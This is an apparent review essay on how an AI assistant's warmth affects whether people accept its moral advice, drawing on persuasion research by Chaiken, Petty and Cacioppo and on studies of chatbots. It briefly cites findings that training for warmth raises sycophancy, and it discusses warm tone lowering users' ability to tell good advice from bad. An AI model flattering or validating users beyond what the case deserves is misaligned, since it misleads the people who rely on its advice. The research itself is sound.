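# How an AI's warmth and likeability affect the acceptance of its moral judgments

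## What it means to accept a moral judgment from a warm AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about right and wrong, usually in a friendly tone that their developers chose. Research on persuasion has long treated an audience's liking for a speaker as a source of influence separate from the speaker's arguments. Researchers do not yet know whether this applies to moral judgments from a machine. A likeable manner might make people accept more of an AI's conclusions, and might also make them worse at telling its good arguments from its bad ones. Few experiments test this directly, most of them are small, and they often use one word for different things.

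Consider a man who has made a mistake at work. His manager blames a colleague for it, and he asks an AI assistant whether he may stay silent. The assistant's verdict is that he should own up. In a neutral tone the answer might read:

> You should tell your manager that the mistake was yours. Your colleague is taking the blame for something she did not do, and only you can put that right. The longer you wait, the harder your silence will be to explain.

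A warm version:

> I'm sorry, this sounds like a horrible week, and you clearly care about doing the right thing. You should tell your manager that the mistake was yours. Your colleague is taking the blame for something she didn't do, and you're the one person who can put that right. The longer you wait, the harder your silence will be to explain. I know that's hard to hear, and I'm happy to help you find the words.

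And a funny one:

> You should tell your manager that the mistake was yours, ideally before the office printer cracks under questioning. Your colleague is taking the blame for something she didn't do, and only you can put that right. The longer you wait, the harder your silence will be to explain.

The verdict and reasons are the same in each version, so if people who read the warm one are more inclined to confess than people who read the neutral one, the reasons cannot explain the difference. But the versions differ in more than warmth. The warm one is also longer and opens with a small compliment to the man's character, which may by itself push him toward confessing.

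Real products mix tone and content far more. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the launch announcement for a warmer ChatGPT model, compares how an older and a newer model answered someone who had spilled coffee before a meeting and feared that everyone now thought they were an idiot. The older model said that most people "probably" didn't think so, and added tips on stains. The newer one said that they didn't, without the "probably", and gave no tips. If a user found the second answer more convincing, the comparison could not show whether this was because of its warmth or its certainty.

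### Who asks, and why the answers sound friendly

About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly one in four do so daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), although the same survey found Americans deeply skeptical of AI. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports one billion weekly users and lists "advice, and complex decisions" among the things they come for. A category covering casual chat, relationship advice and personal reflection has grown to 9% of ChatGPT messages, more than double its share in August 2024, according to OpenAI data reported by Newsday.

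The best count of advice-seeking comes from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops Claude. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that about 6% asked what the user should do in his or her own life. Of the nine topics, health, career, relationships and money made up 76% of these conversations, and ethics shared the rest with four others. This probably understates how often people raise moral questions, because the researchers filed each conversation under its most prominent topic and left out questions in general terms, such as whether lying is ever right. The man with the blamed colleague, for example, would likely count as a career case.

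In a survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of US adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI chatbots. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* states that 26% of that group had used a bot to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs. That is about 7% of internet-using adults, though exploring a belief is a looser activity than asking for a moral verdict.

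The friendly tone is deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, describes the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The company advertised GPT‑5.1 as "warmer by default" and praised its playfulness. A month later it let users turn warmth, enthusiasm and emojis up or down, as Engadget reported in *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Anthropic trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution*, a long description of the character it wants the model to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith hope for "warmth and care" and "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth", and they ask for honesty alongside both.

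### Warmth and the things it gets mistaken for

People judge each other mainly on warmth and competence. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (Clark, Green and Simons, 2019) takes its definitions from the psychologists Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick, who treat warmth as perceived intent and competence as perceived ability. A warm speaker seems friendly, caring and well-meaning, and a competent one seems able and knowledgeable. An AI that communicates only in text has no smile or voice, so it has to convey warmth through its wording, with empathy, reassurance, praise and emojis.

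Fiske and her colleagues also count trustworthiness and morality as parts of warmth. If warmth includes seeming moral, the finding that a warm AI seems more moral is partly true by definition. It still needs testing under a narrower definition of warmth that excludes seeming moral.

Seeming human is a different impression from seeming warm, though the two often occur together. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 58 people chatted with a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 that was instructed to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, independently, one of three levels of competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no detectable effect on them. So warm wording does make a chatbot seem more like a person, but a sarcastic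 chatbot may also seem very human, and a polite ticket machine may seem kind without seeming human.

In the same experiment, instructions to be warmer also raised ratings of competence by about 0.4 points, and instructions to be more competent raised ratings of warmth by roughly a full point. An experimenter who changes only the friendliness of the wording may therefore change how expert the AI seems, and should measure both perceived warmth and perceived competence.

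Warmth is easier to separate from agreement in theory than in practice. The warm answer to the man at work is kind to him but tells him what he did not want to hear. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case deserves, is a different trait from warmth, but *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that training for warmth can increase it.

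A joke may seem affectionate or cutting. OpenAI's menu of styles for ChatGPT lists "Friendly", described as warm and chatty, separately from "Quirky" and "Cynical". The line about the printer might relax a frightened man, or it might make him think the assistant isn't taking his trouble seriously. Either way, it can affect source likeability, which is how much the audience likes whoever delivers a message, regardless of what the message says. Warmth and humor can each increase likeability, but neither always does.

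### Liking the adviser without taking the advice

Suppose the man enjoys the warm answer and likes the assistant. He is satisfied because the answer was quick and clear, and he gives it a thumbs-up. He trusts the assistant, in the sense that he expects its next answer to be reliable, and he would describe it as moral in a survey. His view of the matter may still not have changed at all. Even if it has, he may never go to his manager.

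A person accepts an AI's moral judgment when their own moral judgment or decision moves toward it. The other responses may help to cause acceptance, but measuring them is no substitute for measuring acceptance itself, and they do not rise and fall together. Kadambi and colleagues found that trust depended mainly on competence. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth raised it by 0.6. Participants talked with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships and then rated it, but the researchers did not record whether anyone's opinion changed.

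Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, showed 758 people moral dilemmas and told them to imagine asking a chatbot for advice. Respondents who found the chatbot more likeable also tended to rate it as more able to tell right from wrong, but not as more autonomous or intentional. This was a one-time survey about imagined conversations, so it cannot show whether liking a chatbot leads people to credit it with moral sense or the reverse.

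People's high ratings of an answer are weak evidence that it influenced them. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a preprint in which people rated chatbot replies to moral quandaries as more trustworthy than those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column. Those ratings measure how good the replies seemed. The same article describes a 2023 study in which participants did not believe that a chatbot's moral advice had swayed them, although the judgments of those who read it matched the advice more often than those of a comparable group who had not. Asking people whether an AI influenced their moral judgments is therefore a poor way to find out. Chat logs are not enough either, and Anthropic says that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

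What can settle it is a judgment before the advice and another one after. Advice researchers commonly combine the two in a ratio, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) / (advice − initial judgment)

Suppose the man rates how wrong it would be to stay silent, from 0 (perfectly fine) to 100 (indefensible). He starts at 40, reads the assistant's verdict, which corresponds to 60, and settles on 45. His weight of advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 5/20 = 0.25, meaning he moved a quarter of the way to the assistant's verdict. A weight of 0 would mean no movement, and 1 would mean full adoption. When the only options are to confess or keep quiet, the share of people who switch to the AI's answer measures acceptance instead.

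A figure of 0.25 can include influences other than warmth. Some of the man's five-point shift may come from second thoughts he would have had without any adviser, and some may be a fair response to the reasons. The effect of warmth is the difference between groups. If readers of the neutral answer average 0.25 and readers of the warm one average 0.35, the tone added 0.10. The ratio can't be calculated for someone who already agrees with the AI, because the denominator is zero, so these cases are left out even though a friendly confirmation may have made the person much more certain.

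### When more acceptance is worse

More acceptance is good news only if the advice deserves it. Discernment is the rate at which people accept well-supported advice minus the rate at which they accept poorly supported advice. With invented numbers:

| Tone | Accept well-supported advice | Accept poorly supported advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Warm | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

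If half of the advice is good and half is bad, overall acceptance rises from 45% to 60%. Researchers who measured only overall acceptance would conclude that warmth works. But people have become worse at telling good advice from bad, because warmth raised acceptance of bad advice more than of good advice. Warmth could just as well improve discernment, the gap between the two acceptance rates. A frightened person may follow an argument better once calmed, and warmth might then raise acceptance of good advice to 80% and of bad advice to only 35%, for a discernment of 45 points.

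A warm tone can reduce users' discernment without doing net harm. In the table, warmth adds 10 acceptances for every hundred pieces of good advice and 20 for every hundred pieces of bad advice. If more than two thirds of the assistant's advice is well supported, the extra good acceptances outnumber the extra bad ones. A defender of warm assistants could then argue that warmth is beneficial overall, assuming that accepting bad advice does about as much harm as accepting good advice does good. But this benefit depends on the assistant remaining reliable, and warmth makes users less likely to reject its bad advice if it does not.

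All this requires some way to say which advice is good. With trivia or medical facts, the experimenter can look up the answer and count how often people follow a wrong one. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, and an experimenter who scored one verdict as correct in such a case would be measuring how often people agree with the experimenter. Most people would want the man to confess, but thoughtful people would start to disagree if the mistake were trivial, or if he were his family's only earner and certain to lose his job.

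Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the quality of the argument while keeping the verdict the same. A poor case for confession might say that mistakes at work always come out in the end and that most people in the man's position would own up. The first claim is doubtful, and the second, even if true, does not show that he ought to confess. Presenting both the good case and the poor case in a neutral and a warm tone lets researchers measure discernment without deciding what the man should do. Both cases should recommend the same thing. If the good arguments always favoured confession and the poor ones silence, a participant who simply believed in honesty would look discerning even without reading the arguments.

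A "warm" chatbot that replaced its reasons with an anecdote would change its arguments and its apparent expertise along with its tone. Clark and colleagues wanted to compare statistical arguments with personal stories of equal quality, so they had 75 people rate them beforehand. On weight loss, the story was rated clearly higher, at 5.37 against 4.63 on a seven-point scale. They later set that topic aside because they could not separate the effect of a better argument from the effect of a story. In their main experiments, a speaker who told a story about a bank seemed slightly warmer and distinctly less competent than one who cited figures about it.

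Their measure of quality would not work for studying discernment, though. It combined how good the advice was with how persuasive it seemed and how likely someone would be to follow it. That suits a study of impressions, but it would make a study of discernment circular, because whatever persuades people would count as well supported. A study of discernment needs raters who see only the neutral wording and judge whether the factual claims are true and whether the reasons bear on the verdict.

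## How liking a speaker changes minds

Persuasion researchers have been pairing good and poor arguments with different speakers for decades. In some early experiments an expert or attractive speaker changed more minds, and in others the speaker made little difference. Two theories from around 1980 offer much the same explanation for this inconsistency, which is that a speaker's qualities matter most to people who are not thinking hard about the arguments.

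### Two theories of persuasion

Petty and Cacioppo (1986) argue in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that a message can persuade through its substance or through the speaker's appearance and demeanor. Which matters more depends on elaboration, meaning how much a person thinks about the points that bear on the issue. People need motivation to elaborate, which they have when the issue affects them, and the ability to do so, which takes enough time, knowledge and quiet. When both are high, people take the "central route", in which they examine the reasons, compare them with what they already know, and form a view that depends on how well the reasons hold up. When either is low, they take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues that don't require examining the reasons, such as a title or a pleasant manner. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and between them people do some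 of both.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction. Systematic processing means working through the content of a message, and Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) stress that it is unlikely unless people are both able and motivated to do it. Heuristic processing means applying a simple rule to something easy to notice. Two such rules are that experts are usually right and that people generally agree with people they like. These rules save effort but lead to more mistakes. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, therefore expected people to use them when little depends on the answer, and to examine the arguments when it is important to be right.

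If the man whose colleague is taking the blame has a free evening and knows his job may depend on what he does, both theories predict that he will weigh the assistant's reasons and that its friendliness will matter little. Friendliness should matter more if he is exhausted, or if he is asking idly about a stranger's dilemma he read about online. Both theories also hold that opinions people have thought through last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behavior better than opinions based on a cue such as friendliness.

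Petty and Cacioppo disagree with Chaiken about whether cues such as a speaker's likeability still influence someone who is thinking hard. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as people think more carefully about the arguments. In Chaiken's model, a person can use cues and weigh arguments at the same time, so liking the speaker may add to the effect of the arguments or change how the person interprets them.

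### Chaiken's experiments

Chaiken gave 207 students at the University of Massachusetts a transcript of an interview with a university administrator. Asked how he liked working with undergraduates, he praised them as responsible and mature in some versions and called them irresponsible and immature in others. He then gave either two or six arguments that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, or that the university should switch to a trimester system.

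To vary involvement, she told all the students that they would return later to discuss an assigned topic. For half of them it was the topic in the transcript, so they had a reason to get it right. This table shows how far opinions moved toward the administrator's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic:

| Student expects to discuss the topic | Likeable, six arguments | Likeable, two arguments | Unlikeable, six arguments | Unlikeable, two arguments |
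|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| No | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Students who expected a discussion changed their opinions about 1.7 points more after six arguments than after two. The likeable speaker's advantage in this group was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Among the other students, the likeable speaker had a significant advantage of 1.4 points, while six arguments had an advantage of about 0.8 points over two, which was not significant.

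Both theories predict this pattern, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another without differing reliably between the groups. Chaiken tested whether involvement changed the effects of liking and of the number of arguments, and neither test came close to significance (p = .25 and .24).

In the top row, involved students given six arguments were persuaded slightly more by the man who had insulted them. With two arguments, the likeable speaker moved them 2.20 points and the unlikeable one only 0.48. The three-way interaction that would confirm this difference was only marginal, but the pattern fits Chaiken's suggestion elsewhere in the paper that even involved people judge by the speaker when the arguments don't give them enough to decide the matter. Many chatbot answers give a verdict and two or three reasons, which is closer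 to her two-argument message than to her six-argument one.

About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students and asked for their opinions again, in what seemed to be an unrelated campus survey. Among uninvolved students who had read the likeable speaker, the change in opinion shrank from 2.59 points to 1.65. Among involved students who had read the same speaker, the change lasted, measuring 2.48 points at first and 2.78 in the phone survey. If a warm chatbot works the same way, an experiment that measures opinions only at the end of the conversation will overstate the chatbot's lasting influence on people who weren't thinking hard.

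Chaiken's second experiment paired a likeable speaker who gave one argument with an unlikeable speaker who gave five. She told 80 students in Toronto that their university might adopt trimesters either soon or several years later. Students who thought the change was years away moved 4.68 points for the likeable speaker and 2.18 for the unlikeable one. Those who thought it was close, and so were more involved, moved 2.78 points for the likeable speaker and 3.73 for the unlikeable one, but this difference was not significant. This time, involvement significantly affected which speaker persuaded students more. But because liking and the number of arguments varied together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

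Neither experiment isolates the effect of liking. In the first, students also rated the likeable administrator as more expert, sincere, trustworthy and unbiased. The more expert they thought he was, the more their opinions changed, but his attractiveness had little connection with the size of the change. Chaiken concluded that if uninvolved students were using a simple rule, it was probably about expertise. The same problem arises with chatbots, since Kadambi and colleagues found that instructing a chatbot to be warmer also raised ratings of its competence.

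Chaiken's study also had no neutral speaker. It compared a man who praised students with one who insulted them, so part of the gap in persuasion may come from students discounting what a rude man said. For AI, the practical question is usually whether a warm assistant persuades more than a neutral one, which is a much milder contrast.

### Crossing the speaker with the quality of the argument

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, pointed out another weakness. A reader can notice that a message contains six arguments without thinking about any of them, and can use the number as a shortcut for judging the message. They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality.

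Researchers told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was considering a comprehensive exam that seniors would have to pass to graduate. Some students were told it would start the next year, when it could affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. They then heard a strong or weak recorded argument for the exam, supposedly from either a Carnegie commission chaired by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. The strong version cited evidence, such as that these exams had reversed falling test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken the exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

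The attitude scores below are standardized, with higher scores meaning more support for the exam. Students who heard no message scored −0.18.

| Exam starts | Strong, expert | Strong, non-expert | Weak, expert | Weak, non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students strongly preferred good arguments to bad ones and hardly cared who had made them. When it could not affect them, a weak case from the commission was more persuasive than a strong case from the high school class, though the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, involvement increased the effect of argument quality and reduced the effect of the source's expertise. Both interactions were significant, unlike the corresponding ones in Chaiken's first experiment.

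Researchers can measure people's discernment by comparing how much they agree with strong and weak arguments. If a speaker's warmth makes people less careful, the gap in agreement shrinks. If they check the arguments as carefully as before but are somewhat more willing to agree with a friendly speaker, agreement rises equally for both kinds of argument and the gap stays the same. An experiment that uses only strong arguments could find the same rise in agreement in either case.

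Petty and colleagues found that involvement in the issue changed how much more strong arguments persuaded people than weak ones. They report that the source's expertise had no significant effect on this gap, so they did not show that an expert source makes people less careful. Their experiment shows that people rely on the source when they are already thinking little. Whether a likeable source can cause people to think less is a separate question, and it matters more for judging a warm AI.

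The weak point of these designs is how they define a strong argument. Petty and colleagues called arguments strong if they had drawn mostly favorable thoughts in a pretest, and weak if they had drawn mostly objections. This is circular in the same way as the quality ratings that Clark and colleagues used. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that these labels combine strength, roughly how likely a claimed consequence is, with valence, roughly how much people would welcome it. Someone may reject "you should confess because your manager will respect you" because he thinks the respect is unlikely, or because he doesn't care what his manager thinks. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) describes a method for judging arguments independently of their effects, using a set of critical questions for each type of argument.

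### Four ways liking can work

In later versions of the elaboration likelihood model, liking is more than a shortcut. The same trait can affect people differently depending on how much they are thinking, according to the summary of the theory in *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999).

When people think very little, they use liking as a cue and agree because the speaker seems nice. When they think hard, they may treat a speaker's qualities as evidence. For example, the attractiveness of a person advertising a beauty product may be a sign that the product works. Likewise, if the man asks how to apologize to his colleague without making things worse, a tactful answer from the assistant demonstrates the skill he is asking about. It is much less obvious that tact is evidence about whether he should confess.

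Between these extremes, people may be unsure whether a message is worth their attention, and liking the speaker can help them decide. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a 1983 experiment by Puckett, Petty, Cacioppo and Fisher in which a socially attractive source made people more likely to agree with strong arguments and less likely to agree with weak ones, apparently because they read more carefully. A warm AI that had this effect would help its users tell strong arguments from weak ones.

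Liking can also bias people who are thinking hard, by making them read unclear arguments more charitably. Chaiken and Maheswaran studied this with source credibility in *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994). When the task mattered little to participants, the source's credibility alone determined their attitudes. When the task mattered and the arguments were clearly strong or clearly weak, their attitudes depended on the arguments. The source affected how people judged the arguments only when the task mattered and the arguments were ambiguous. These people had weighed the reasons, and would probably say so, but the source had affected how they weighed them.

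With this many roles, the theory can explain almost any result unless researchers establish beforehand how much people are thinking. Even that may not be enough, because in research on mood that Kruglanski and Thompson also describe, a good mood made people who were thinking moderately hard think less. A warm answer could make the man pay closer attention because he likes the assistant, or less attention because it has cheered him up. The theory allows for both effects, and only an experiment that varies tone and argument quality independently could show which is larger.

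### The case for a single process

Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that there are two routes to persuasion. They argue that people always draw conclusions from whatever they accept as evidence. One person may conclude that freon should be banned because it damages the ozone layer and anything that does so should be banned. Another may reach the same conclusion because an expert wants freon banned and experts are right. In their view, liking a speaker works as evidence only for people who believe that friends give good advice.

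Critics of the two-route account of persuasion argue that experiments found two routes because of how researchers arranged the materials. Information about the source was usually a line or two at the start, while the arguments came later and took more effort to read. A reader with little motivation would use the short, easy part, whatever it contained.

To test this, the researchers made the information about the source longer. Students at the University of Maryland read a one-page résumé that showed the author of a letter to be either an expert on higher education or a specialist in physical education for young children. They then read his mixed set of arguments for a comprehensive exam and rated the proposal on a scale from −4 to 4. Uninvolved students, whom the exam could not affect, rated it at −0.54 if the author was an expert and −0.01 if he wasn't, which was not a significant difference.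 Involved students, whom it could affect, rated it at 0.22 and −0.95. The source now influenced only the involved readers, the reverse of the usual finding. In a further experiment with 174 students, brief arguments placed at the start worked as cues usually do, in that their quality affected uninvolved readers but made little difference to involved ones.

A defender of two routes could reply that the résumé biased the involved readers' thinking, which both theories allow. Kruglanski and Thompson checked the thoughts participants listed afterwards. The source had affected their thoughts about the exam in general and the new arguments they came up with, but in the experiments with long résumés it had not affected their thoughts about the letter's arguments. Whether this counts as biased thinking depends on how broadly one defines it. Kruglanski and Thompson's objection about length also has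 less force against Chaiken's 1980 study, because their own comparison lists her information about the speaker as roughly as long as the arguments.

The objection matters for chatbots because their warmth runs through a conversation that may last an hour, rather than appearing in one line at the top of the page, and users form an impression of the assistant as they go. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, someone with a serious problem who reads every word may be more influenced by that impression than someone who skims, so a high personal stake doesn't guarantee protection. However, they varied expertise, and a long display of friendliness may not have the same effect as a long résumé.

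### How large source effects are

The meta-analysis *Source effects in communication and persuasion research* found that differences between sources explained an average of 9% of the variation in the outcomes studied, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. This is a substantial effect for social psychology, but the average includes only studies that reported significant findings, and would be lower if it included the rest.

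Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2021), in *The Effects of Source Credibility*, combined studies to test the central prediction that a source matters more to people who can't or won't think about the message. They found this effect only when people had no prior attitude and could not form one from the message. Even then, the source's influence faded quickly. On this evidence, people who already have a view or receive clear reasons should be harder to sway with a credible source than the simple version of either theory suggests.

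Much of this research concerns credibility. Clark and colleagues link credibility to competence and liking to warmth, so results about experts may not apply to a speaker who is merely nice. The settings are also narrow, since many experiments asked students about university policies. *Persuasive Communication of Risk Information* (Verplanken, 1991) is an exception. It reports a field experiment on the risks of burning coal for electricity, with adults of various ages and educational backgrounds. Highly credible sources were more persuasive only for people who were unlikely to think much about the message.

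### Whether people think hard about moral questions

Chaiken's theory seems to imply that people think carefully about moral questions. She expected people to process information systematically whenever their judgment has important consequences, including for others, and gave jurors' verdicts as an example. The man's decision will affect his colleague and himself, so the assistant's warmth should have little influence on him.

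Both theories also require that people be able to think carefully about an argument, which may be harder when the subject is moral. A student can check whether exams raised test scores elsewhere, but it is harder to see how to check that loyalty to a family outweighs fairness to a colleague. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards. He describes people who still condemn a harmless act of incest after every reason they offer has failed. He also argues that a friend's verdict can shift a person's judgment without any argument. If he is right, an adviser's likeability could have more influence in ethics than in most other subjects.

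Research on moral conviction, the sense that an attitude expresses one's basic beliefs about right and wrong, suggests a limit to how far liking a speaker changes minds. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka confronted people who opposed torture with a group that supported it. The more strongly participants felt their opposition as a moral conviction, the less they gave way. Such attitudes can still change. In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty found that people who saw their view as a moral one resisted moral counterarguments less than practical ones. Someone who withstands a unanimous group is unlikely to give in to a friendly tone, though neither study varied how likeable the speaker was.

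People with strong convictions do not always think carefully, though. Petty and Cacioppo expect people to stop thinking, or to think defensively, when an issue touches their central values. A man who is sure that honesty is sacred may reject advice to stay silent without considering it, however good the reasons or warm the speaker.

So the two predictions may apply to different moral questions. Being nice to people with a settled conviction about torture or abortion should do little to change their minds. The man at work cares about the answer but has no settled view about his own case, and there are considerations on both sides. Under these conditions, Chaiken and Maheswaran found that a source biases careful thinking, and Kumkale and colleagues would expect the source to matter most if the reasons leave him unable to decide. Many of the questions people bring to an AI are probably like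 his, because people who are certain have less reason to ask.

### From human speakers to machines

All of these theories describe how people respond to other people. The main reason to expect similar responses to machines is a series of experiments by Clifford Nass and his colleagues. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), Nass, Steuer and Tauber retested findings about how people treat each other, with a computer in place of one of the people. People who had just worked with a computer rated it more highly when they gave the rating on that computer than on a different one, as if they were being polite to it. The computers were ordinary desktop machines without a face or a personality.

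Other experiments came closer to testing persuasion. Fogg and Nass reported in *Silicon Sycophants* (1997) that people thought better of a computer that praised them, even when they knew the praise had nothing to do with their work. In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told some participants that they and a computer were a team that would succeed or fail together. These participants found the computer's information friendlier and of higher quality, and they followed its suggestions more. Nass and his colleagues thought this happened because people apply social habits without thinking, not because they believe computers have feelings. Chaiken's uninvolved students might have applied a rule about likeable speakers in much the same way.

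To test the effect of warmth, Dai and MacDorman (2018), in *The doctor's digital double*, had 738 people play a patient in an online consultation with a doctor, who was either an actor on film or a computer-animated copy with the actor's voice. The doctor was either encouraging and caring or rude and demeaning, but about 60% of his words, including the medical explanation, were the same in both versions. People were more willing to follow his advice when he was kind, and more willing when he was animated than when he was filmed. Kindness also raised ratings of his competence by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, while news that he had won a fellowship, instead of facing a malpractice suit, raised them by only 0.11. As in Chaiken's experiments, the kind speaker also seemed more able, and the comparison was with an unpleasant speaker instead of a neutral one.

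In *The CASA Theory No Longer Applies to Desktop Computers* (2023), Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as they would a person. She suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new to them and stop once it is familiar. The effect may be stronger and last longer with chatbots, because a chatbot that can hold a conversation gives people far more reason to respond socially than a 1990s desktop did. But many people are already familiar with chatbots. If Heyselaar is right, experiments on first encounters with a warm chatbot could overestimate its influence on people who have used it every day for years.

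## Whether warmth is evidence of good moral judgment

Someone who trusts a kind adviser more than a cold one may be reasoning well. An adviser can give bad advice out of ignorance, but he may also know what you should do and tell you something else because it suits him, or answer carelessly because he doesn't mind how things turn out for you. If kindness makes either of the last two less likely, it is a reason to trust him more.

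### Why a kind adviser might deserve more trust

Aristotle gives an early version of this argument in the *Rhetoric*. He writes that, apart from any proofs, listeners believe a speaker who seems to have practical wisdom, virtue and goodwill, because advice can fail when any of the three is missing. A speaker without practical wisdom gets things wrong. One without virtue may see the truth but not say it. One who has both but lacks goodwill toward his listeners may still keep the best advice to himself.

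Psychologists generally hold that people read warmth as a sign of someone's intentions, which fits this argument. Among people, a kind manner can be evidence of good intentions because it is hard to keep up for years without meaning it. Suppose the man whose colleague is taking the blame asks an old friend what to do. The friend has often been kind to him with nothing to gain, so the man has good grounds for thinking the advice is meant to help him. A stranger who is pleasant for five minutes gives him much less evidence, since a salesperson can do the same just to make a sale.

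Even when a warm manner does indicate goodwill, goodwill does not guarantee good moral judgment. Aristotle lists wisdom separately from goodwill, and affectionate people often give foolish advice. Goodwill toward the person asking a moral question can also distort the answer. The man's mother may tell him to keep quiet because she loves him and fears for his job, even though this is unfair to the colleague.

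### Friendly people and good people

Goodwin (2015) argues that the usual definition of warmth combines two different things, friendliness and trustworthiness. His examples include Ludwig Wittgenstein, who was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students, and L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, whom he describes as charming but of dubious character.

To separate the two, Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin (2014), in *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation*, began with 170 traits. Groups of people rated how useful each one would be for judging someone's moral character, warmth or abilities, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). Some of the traits used in a later study, with the average ratings for each group, were:

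| Examples of traits | Useful for judging morality | Useful for judging warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Kind, empathetic, humble | 7.30 | 7.47 |
| Honest, fair, loyal | 7.64 | 5.50 |
| Funny, playful, sociable | 5.15 | 7.32 |
| Intelligent, creative, musical | 3.94 | 3.84 |

These ratings suggest that people would regard an AI's apparent empathy as good evidence about its morals as well as its warmth. They would regard humor alone as much weaker evidence about its morals, though still stronger than musical talent.

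The researchers then compared how much each kind of trait affected overall impressions. When participants rated people they knew or US presidents, purely moral traits such as honesty explained almost eight times as much of the variation in impressions as purely sociable ones. In experiments with descriptions of people in 12 roles, including a surgeon, a judge and a close friend, moral traits had more influence in nine roles and about the same influence in the other three. When people read 235 *New York Times* obituaries, information about the dead person's sociable warmth did help to predict their impressions, but information about moral character explained more than two and a half times as much. All these studies measured how positive an impression someone made, not whether people would accept that person's view of a moral question.

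Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When It's Bad To Be Friendly and Smart*, tested whether people who see someone as friendly also see them as moral. They asked 507 people to rate six individuals they knew, such as a parent, a teacher and someone they disliked, on 18 traits. The ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers identified as morality, sociability and competence. Morality had an average correlation of .53 with competence but only .30 with sociability, so participants were only a little more likely to think someone was good if they thought that person was friendly. The study measured perceptions, so it can't show whether friendly people are actually more moral.

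Friendliness can make an immoral person seem worse. In one experiment, 225 people read about a man called Mike, whose conduct was described as moral, slightly immoral or very immoral. They then said how their impression would change if they learned that he was sociable, outgoing or friendly. These traits improved the impression of a moral Mike, slightly improved that of a slightly immoral Mike, and worsened that of a very immoral Mike. In another experiment, 113 students said they would prefer an immoral person to be unsociable.

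According to the researchers, people use morality to judge what someone is trying to do, and sociability to judge how easily he will find others to help him. In a separate experiment with 640 people, participants rated sociable characters about two points more likely to succeed on a nine-point scale. Sociability would therefore make someone with good aims more appealing and someone with bad aims more worrying. However, friendliness didn't always worsen impressions of immoral people. In two of the experiments it improved them, though by less than it did for moral people, and in a third it made no difference to them.

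Kindness seems to work differently from friendliness. *When a virtue is not a virtue* (Piazza, Goodwin and colleagues, 2014) found that people thought better of a terrorist's morals if he was kind, and worse if he was dedicated. A warm chatbot usually conveys friendliness through chattiness and emojis, and kindness through sympathy and concern. If people treat kindness as a moral trait in itself, the sympathetic wording is more likely than the chattiness to make them think the chatbot has good morals.

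Participants in these experiments also knew that Mike was immoral before they learned that he was friendly. The man at work has no such information about the assistant. Its friendliness might begin to look sinister if he learned that it had given other people terrible advice, but until then he has no reason to hold that friendliness against it.

### What warmth can show in an AI

A chatbot can be made to sound kind without years of good intentions. A developer can train it to use a kind tone or add a line to its instructions, and ChatGPT users can choose one from a menu. Changing the tone does not improve the intentions of the system or the company behind it.

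If an assistant is equally warm in every answer, its warmth also reveals nothing about any particular answer. When a friend who usually jokes turns grave, the man learns something about how serious his situation is. An assistant set to be warm would probably have sounded just as caring if it had advised him to stay silent.

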